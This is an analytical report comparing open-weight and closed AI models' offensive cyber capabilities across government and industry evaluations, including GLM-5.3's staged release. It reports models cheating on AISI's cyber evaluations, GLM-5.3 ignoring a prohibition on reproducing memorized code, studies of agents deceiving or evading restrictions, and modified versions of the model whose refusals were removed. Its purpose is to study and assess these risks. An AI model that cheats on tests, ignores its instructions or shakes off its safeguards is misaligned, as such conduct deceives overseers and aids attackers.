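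AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's results for a slightly later model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, fit that range. Kimi K2 Thinking was released in November 2025 and still performed below Claude Opus 4, released six months earlier, on cyber tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

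Someone could run V4-Pro on the range about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The repeated attempts would help if the model's failures were mostly random, but much less if it got stuck in the same place each time, as gpt-oss tended to do in OpenAI's cyber tests.

The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a completed run would not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also warns that the results cover only cybersecurity and do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

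### CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested the same DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and reported on 1 May that it performed about as well as GPT-5, a closed model from eight months earlier. CAISI's overall score combined nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The score comes from a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If many students answer many questions, a statistician can estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. On its published scale, a model with capability *c* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

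*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *c*)/400)).

The odds of success are the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing it, *p*/(1 − *p*) = 10^((*c* − *d*)/400). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 400 points means ten times the odds, and 200 points means the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times.

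If the stronger of two models solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, its odds of success are 1. A model 200 points lower has odds of 1/3.16, or 0.316, so it solves 0.316/1.316, or 24%, of the same tasks. On easier or harder tasks, the same 200-point gap produces a different difference in the share of tasks solved.

| Stronger model solves | Model 200 points lower solves | Model 460 points lower solves |
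|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 57% |
| 50% | 24% | 7% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. But on a benchmark of mostly easy tasks, the weaker model can score nearly as high as the stronger one.

| Benchmark (% solved) | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
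| CTF-Archive-Diamond, difficult hacking challenges | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench, rewriting software in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it by 17 percentage points in abstract reasoning. A single capability score hides these differences, so the eight-month lag is an average across subjects, not a measure of the lag in hacking. CAISI also had limited evidence of V4 Pro's hacking ability, because it ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used the statistical model to estimate the overall result.

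DeepSeek's own report gives very different results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out only about two months earlier. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, are not public, which makes it much harder for a developer to train on the questions.

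CAISI found a smaller cost advantage for V4 Pro than AISI later did because CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model with a similar overall score, while AISI compared it with Anthropic's largest models. In CAISI's comparison, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Most of the price gap in AISI's figures may therefore reflect the price of Anthropic's largest models rather than a general difference between open and closed models.

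### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service and announced that it would publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. In the assessment, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best US models.

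| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, completed runs | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a flaw it is told about into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for intermediate stages, such as reliably crashing the program. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

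The institutes did not convert these results into months, and the lag would differ from row to row. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. K3, an open model, completed it in July, a lag of about three months by first completion. But K3 had not matched the best models' reliability on that test, and it had not begun to catch up on arbitrary code execution.

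First completion is also a noisy measure. If K3 has a 10% chance of completing the range on each run, all ten runs would fail about 35% of the time. The institutes might then have reported that no open model could complete the range, even though K3 would have been just as capable.

The assessment was also preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. As a result, K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. The other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so K3's score has a wider margin of error.

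Even so, the institutes conclude from the completed run that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The four publicly released models that had completed the range before were all closed.

### Why the estimates differ

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity alone, based on the newer GLM-5.3. UK AISI had earlier reported a lag of four to eight months, based on external data.

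| Estimate | Lag in months | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 models | 6 to 10 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | Chinese and US models in five subjects |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Open and closed models on a general index |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks |
| Barry | 6 to 7 | Open and closed models on a cyber index |

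Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was two months behind on the benchmarks its developer reported, five months behind on AISI's short tasks, more than seven months behind on AISI's range, and eight months behind on CAISI's combined score.

Open models seem to do better on short, self-contained problems than on tasks that need a long chain of decisions. But they also trail closed models on some shorter tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, which test visual and spatial reasoning.

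Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found similar trends on public and private benchmarks but a gap almost twice as large on the private ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions, or similar ones, without meaning to cheat. Private tests might exaggerate the gap, according to the same analysis, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse.

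Limits on how much a model may write also affect the result. CAISI allowed one million tokens, weighted by type, on each hacking challenge, while AISI allowed 2.5 million on each attempt at a short task. AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit on the range, according to AISI. If the strongest models make the best use of extra tokens, a low limit understates their lead. AISI checked for this in July by repeating the comparison on all 96 of its short tasks with a 50-million-token limit, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

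Even on a single index, the same gap can look smaller in months than in points. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on its index, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag measures how long ago closed models passed the open model's level, while the points measure how far ahead closed models are now. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in the same week as Kimi K2.6.

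With its margin of error, K2.6's score ranges from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score. Some of that error probably affects all models alike, so the ranking of the two models is more certain than the overlap suggests. But a difference of a month or two between published lags is too small to mean much.

### The case against CAISI's figure

Sceptics have some reason to question CAISI's eight-month estimate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and its duties include assessing international competition in AI. CAISI describes itself as a key part of its parent agency's efforts to advance American leadership in AI. It might therefore prefer tests on which American models are well ahead. Nobody outside CAISI can repeat the PortBench tests, and Epoch's general estimate of the gap is half as long.

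CAISI's headline chart also compares countries, plotting the best US models against the best Chinese ones. The leading Chinese models have mostly been open and the leading US models closed, so the gap is a fair approximation of the lag between open and closed models. It would no longer be one if a US developer released a strong open model or a Chinese developer released a strong closed one.

CAISI anticipated several of these objections. It fixed its benchmarks in advance and ran V4 Pro on rented data-centre processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a serious hosting fault unlikely, and published the results in which V4 Pro tied or beat an American model. AISI, which belongs to another government, tested the same model on AISI's cyber range and found that it lagged by more than seven months.

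CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag therefore seems credible as an average across its subjects, including its private tests, but it is a poor guide to how soon an open model will match a particular hacking ability. AISI's tests are better suited to that question, though the public cannot rerun all of them either.

### Are the models tested on equal terms?

In the joint test of Kimi K3, the US models ran with the safeguards around them switched off. This makes the test suitable for comparing capability but not misuse, as with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss and o3. The lag starts from when an ability first existed, which may be well before anyone who would misuse it could access it.

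On The Last Ones, the best closed model completed 7 of 10 runs and K3 completed 1. By the formula from the background, if the closed model's host blocked nine in ten of the runs that would have succeeded, misusers would complete 0.7 runs in ten with it, fewer than with K3. The two models' completion rates would be equal if the host blocked six in seven, or about 86%. These figures are rough because there were so few runs, and real safeguards don't block attempts at random. But an open model that is months behind can still be more useful to a criminal than a closed model whose host blocks most misuse.

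AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and says its results probably underestimate them slightly. Malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, would have been a much stronger test.

CAISI's scores allow a rough estimate of how much the lag could change under stronger testing. GPT-5, from August 2025, was about level with V4 Pro at 800 points, and Opus 4.6 reached 999 in February 2026. If closed models improved steadily in between, they gained about 33 points a month. If better tools or further training raised V4 Pro by 100 points, which would multiply its odds of solving a given task by about 1.8, it would match closed models from around November 2025, and its lag would shrink from eight months to about five.

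No one has shown that such a gain is possible for V4 Pro, but anyone can keep trying to achieve one, so an open model's lag can shrink after evaluators have finished testing it.

AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If open and closed models cheat at different rates, their scores overstate their skill by different amounts, so the measured lag could be too long or too short.

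### The December range and what a month is worth

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route to the target. AISI gave the model an objective but no hints, and the model had to find its own way to administrative control of the research systems.

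Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* gives the typical times and costs.

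| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

In AISI's July results, GPT-5.6 Sol got further than any other model on The Last Ones and nearly completed it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If two open models came out on the same day, one matching Sol and the other matching Astra, their lags would differ by only a few months, and they might look almost equally capable on The Last Ones. But the model matching Sol would fail Zero Energy every time, while the one matching Astra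 would succeed every time.

The size of the improvement from Sol to Astra depends on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models on another set of challenges. The average success rate in simulated network attacks rose only from 94% to 100%, because Sol was already close to the maximum. In finding and exploiting software flaws, it rose from 85% to 100%. Skill at evading detection hardly changed, at 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra. Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed in attacking fully hardened targets.

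Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to respond, so it could not show whether the models would evade a defender. Help Net Security lists other limits. The simulated company was small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details, so the result is about what the models can do once they are inside a network.

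AISI expects that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, but models still progressed faster than it expected, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

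When progress speeds up, each month of lag means a larger gap in capability, as CAISI's scores showed in spring. Closed models gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Eleven weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6. More than half of the gap between V4 Pro and the frontier therefore opened in less than a third of the eight-month lag.

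Another measure is the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the open model can (2^(6/4.7)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lead would let it complete tasks four times as long.

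The lag in months can therefore shrink even if the capability gap does not. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026. If the doubling time had fallen in the same proportion, from 4.7 months to about 3.2, closed models would be just as far ahead in task length. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed the 4.7-month trend, though it did not know whether they marked a lasting change.

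The abilities that open models are about to acquire also matter to defenders. According to UK AISI, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks that needed less than a year of experience. Open models that trailed them by eight months were therefore little cause for concern. If an open model matched GPT-6 Astra after only four months, anyone would have a tool that can take over a hardened simulated network for a few hundred dollars.

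The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on computer security. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cited AISI's figure of a four to six month lag and said that open models would probably have cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, a lag of that length would end between January and March 2027. Haigh also thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. But he said the December test does not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

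Haigh's forecast assumes that open models will follow the latest jump as quickly as they followed earlier ones. AISI declined to predict whether they would in its July study. In that month's tests, the best open model could not turn any of 41 browser flaws into arbitrary code execution. Moonshot later decided to remove hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which could lengthen the lag if other developers did the same. But the lag depends on the strongest open model, so one capable developer that kept the material would be enough to shorten it again.

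## The release of GLM-5.3 and the outside tests of it

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published two open-weight models. Each was the best open-weight model at hacking when government institutes tested it. The non-profit SaferAI evaluated the earlier one, GLM-5.2, and found that it trailed two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by only a few months in cybersecurity and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI measured a similar lag in cybersecurity.

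The models differed much more in what they refused. GLM-5.2 attempted every offensive cyber task and every biology task with a possible harmful use. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

His claim agrees with the formula from the background section, but better refusals would not have made GLM-5.2 much safer once others had its weights. CAISI gives the same warning about its own tests. In those tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards did.

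### A release in stages

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It made the model available immediately through its API and coding products but held back the weights for about two weeks of further safety testing, as My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports. Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

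Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of open weights. Concordia is not an independent observer, because it later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

Z.ai says in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability developed faster than the company had expected. However, Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

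GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the work as fine-tuning GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can build exploits, GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks within the shorter time limit and GLM-5.3 completed 105. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so others could also have trained it further, which matters to anyone who had assessed its risks. Most outsiders lack Z.ai's computing power and training tasks, but a rival company or a government might have them. OpenAI's extra cyber training had barely helped gpt-oss, and that result turned out to be a poor guide to how much further training could improve GLM-5.2.

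### What Z.ai published about its tests

The model card compares GLM-5.3 with other models on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and CyberGym, which tests how well models find known software flaws. The card labels one column Claude Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen of Reuters report the same cyber scores for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

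| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (%) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The card's footnotes give the number of tasks, the software around the model and the websites it could reach, which helps others repeat or dispute the tests. Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym hours for how fast each model generates text, so that a slow hosting service would not count against a model. noze points out that Z.ai's footnote lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models it ran on this test, so the closed models' figures must come from elsewhere. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results when Baptista and Chen reported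 them in August.

The card contains no results from the safety tests that caused the delay, no refusal rates, and no estimate of what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. It shows how well GLM-5.3 builds exploits, but not what Z.ai changed during the delay or what finding would have stopped the release.

### Three evaluations after publication

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks. The US models in the comparison included some that only vetted users could access.

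Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. In its main test, which used ExploitBench's Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). Kimi K3, announced four weeks before GLM-5.3, had not achieved arbitrary code execution on any of these flaws in the joint test by the UK and US institutes.

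GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of cases on an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports rates of 6% for Mythos and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Anthropic also had researchers work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws and combined them into a working exploit. This took the model eight hours and required 20 minutes of a researcher's time and $20.40 in API fees. Because the researcher was an expert, the result is weak evidence of what a novice could achieve at the same price.

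Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra, tested whole attacks rather than single exploits. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes scenarios in which a model must choose among several routes, obey constraints and recover when something goes wrong. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In the scenarios it completed, it started with access to one application, moved through the simulated network and extracted the target data. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 had performed best on short technical tasks.

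A separate Irregular test casts some doubt on GLM-5.3's skill at finding vulnerabilities. The researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code, and code the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted change without identifying why it is dangerous. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when the researchers explicitly prohibited it. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorized code, so the problem affects both sides of a comparison between open and closed models.

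Memory of this kind would be much less useful for finding a flaw that was already in the original code. The previously unknown browser flaws found in Anthropic's sessions are therefore better evidence of real skill, although those sessions were few and supervised, and did not measure a success rate.

### How near parity fits with a four-month lag

Anthropic's result and CAISI's estimate agree more closely than they first appear to. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model that had only just matched Mythos Preview would have a lag of four months. Anthropic also said that its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

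The gap looks much larger when the closed model is newer or the task is longer.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | When the closed model appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 12% of attempts | 14%, Mythos Preview | April 2026 |
| CyberGym, finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8%, Mythos 5 | By June 2026 |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | 54.4% | 78.0%, Mythos 5 | By June 2026 |
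| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 15% of tasks | 28%, Mythos 5 | By June 2026 |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |

The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the scenarios in the last row were not identical. The two fractions can therefore be compared only roughly. Whether a model completes a scenario "at least once" also depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

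CyberGym is a poor way to tell these models apart. All eight models on Z.ai's card scored between 77% and 85% on it, but they completed anywhere from 14 to 216 ExploitGym tasks at the shorter time limit. On CyberGym alone, GLM-5.3 appears to have caught up with Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 completed nearly twice as many exploit tasks in six hours.

The two ExploitBench rows use different scoring. Z.ai's score gives credit for intermediate stages and combines the best progress from three runs at each flaw, while Anthropic counted how many separate attempts produced a complete exploit. A third measure is the number of flaws exploited. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest stage on 21 of the 41 flaws in an earlier test with occasional human hints. A model that needed several tries at each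 flaw could exploit half of them and still fail most of its attempts, but an attacker usually needs only one attempt to work.

Anthropic's figures of 12% and 14% are also too close to rank the two models. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly five percentage points. But repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the margin is probably wider for how the models would compare on other flaws.

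Lags longer than four months are also credible for GLM-5.3. Barry estimated six to seven months. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress through attack scenarios, starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. OpenAI's release of Astra in September then widened the capability gap but did not change any of these lags.

### Refusals, and the interests of the testers

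Irregular saw no refusals, but Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 refused a directly malicious request. Both results are plausible because the model's answer depended heavily on how the request was presented. Simple changes to the request or to how testers ran the model got it to engage 64% to 92% of the time, and a modified version engaged every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, modification reduced the refusal rate from above 90% to 3% or less, while the model's scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Kumari reports that several developers published modified versions within days of the launch.

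Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. The comparison fairly describes what misusers can reach, but it partly reflects a difference in access. Nobody outside Anthropic can modify Claude's weights, regardless of how well the model was trained to refuse. Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did.

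Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells access to closed models and was considering a stock market listing. A report that open models are dangerous supports its business and its call for government testing. Its capability findings are more credible than these interests might suggest, because they put a rival's freely available model almost level with one that Anthropic had kept restricted, and because CAISI reached a similar estimate, though CAISI has its own interest in the contest with China. Z.ai gains customers from high cyber scores, and it too presents the model as good for defenders.

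The capability results make SaferAI's point stronger for GLM-5.3 than for its predecessor. By Anthropic's count, if a host blocked just over a tenth of Mythos Preview's successful attempts, misusers would get fewer working exploits from Mythos Preview than from GLM-5.3 without safeguards. Anthropic went further and withheld Mythos Preview from the general public.

### What the delay could and could not correct

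During the hosted stage, Z.ai controlled GLM-5.3 much as OpenAI controls its closed models. It lost most of that control on 25 August.

| Problem | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps with harmful requests | The developer can retrain it or add filters | Others can undo the training, and the filters cover only the developer's own service |
| It is better at hacking than expected | The developer can try to remove the skill or keep the weights | Every copy keeps the skill |
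| It ignores instructions | The developer can retrain it for all users | The developer can publish a better version, which users may not adopt |
| A customer misuses it | The developer can close the account | The developer cannot see the misuse |
| It can find flaws that nobody has fixed | The developer can warn the software's maintainers and wait | The maintainers have to fix the flaws before an attacker finds them |

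Z.ai said that its testing with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret while it notified the projects. It published the model's weights 11 days later. Maintainers may have fixed some of the 2,383 by then, but anyone who downloaded the model could use it to look for the rest.

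Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders more time. Trusted organisations could use the model from April, about four months before a comparable one was available for download. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic published no end date for the restriction, whereas Z.ai set a deadline before finishing its tests. Z.ai published three days early, which might mean that the tests went well, but its model card gives no criteria for judging this.

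A hosted stage also shows only how people use the model while its refusals and the host's controls are in place. To find out what others could do with the weights, Z.ai would have had to modify the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Outside testers could have helped. AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 23 days after the weights were released, Anthropic's 35 days after, and Irregular's results about two months after. The ignored instructions that Irregular reported are the sort of fault that Z.ai could have worked on in August and then corrected for every user at once.

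Z.ai kept one form of control through its licence. A company with revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before it offers GLM-5.3 as a hosted service, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause could apply to the largest cloud providers, but not to someone running a private copy. It also does not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Anthropic's $20.40 exploit. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times, according to noze.

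The full model is too large for most people to run. At one byte for each of its 753 billion weights, it takes up about 753 gigabytes. Volunteers had published several compressed versions by early September, but the ExploitBench results don't measure how well a heavily compressed copy would work. The model's size therefore prevents casual users from running it for a while, but not a group that can rent a few servers.

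### Z.ai's reply and the evidence of misuse

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. It also had not answered Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) in June, when the security company Graphistry suggested, without proof, that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models. Z.ai's fullest defence of the release came in its August announcement, before the outside evaluations. It argued that a world with open attack surfaces also needs "an open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports the argument that defenders benefit from open models.

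The outside evaluations measure GLM-5.3's capabilities in simulations and do not cover criminal use of it. Researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the attackers cannot have used its published weights. The report does not name the model they used. Reuters counted at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, but found no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators' control.

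Evidence of misuse would be hard to collect even if misuse were common, because an investigator who recovers an exploit may have no way to tell which model wrote it. Before publishing the weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used them.

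## Two proposals for assessing open-weight models, and what developers report now

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 without reporting what others could do with the model after modifying it. Most developers of open models leave similar gaps in their reporting. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the risks that come with open weights. They proposed four approaches of their own, PE1 to PE4, and checked each family against them. One family fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none.

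### What the documentation contains

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, looked at fewer models in more detail. They chose the most downloaded model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025. For each model, they recorded how much space in its documentation the developer gave to five kinds of safeguard: choosing training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing it under tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing its copies and modified versions.

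| Model | Developer | Training data chosen for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
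| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten developers mentioned the other three safeguards. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes. Two developers wrote a few sentences about choosing training data for safety, and none mentioned tampering tests.

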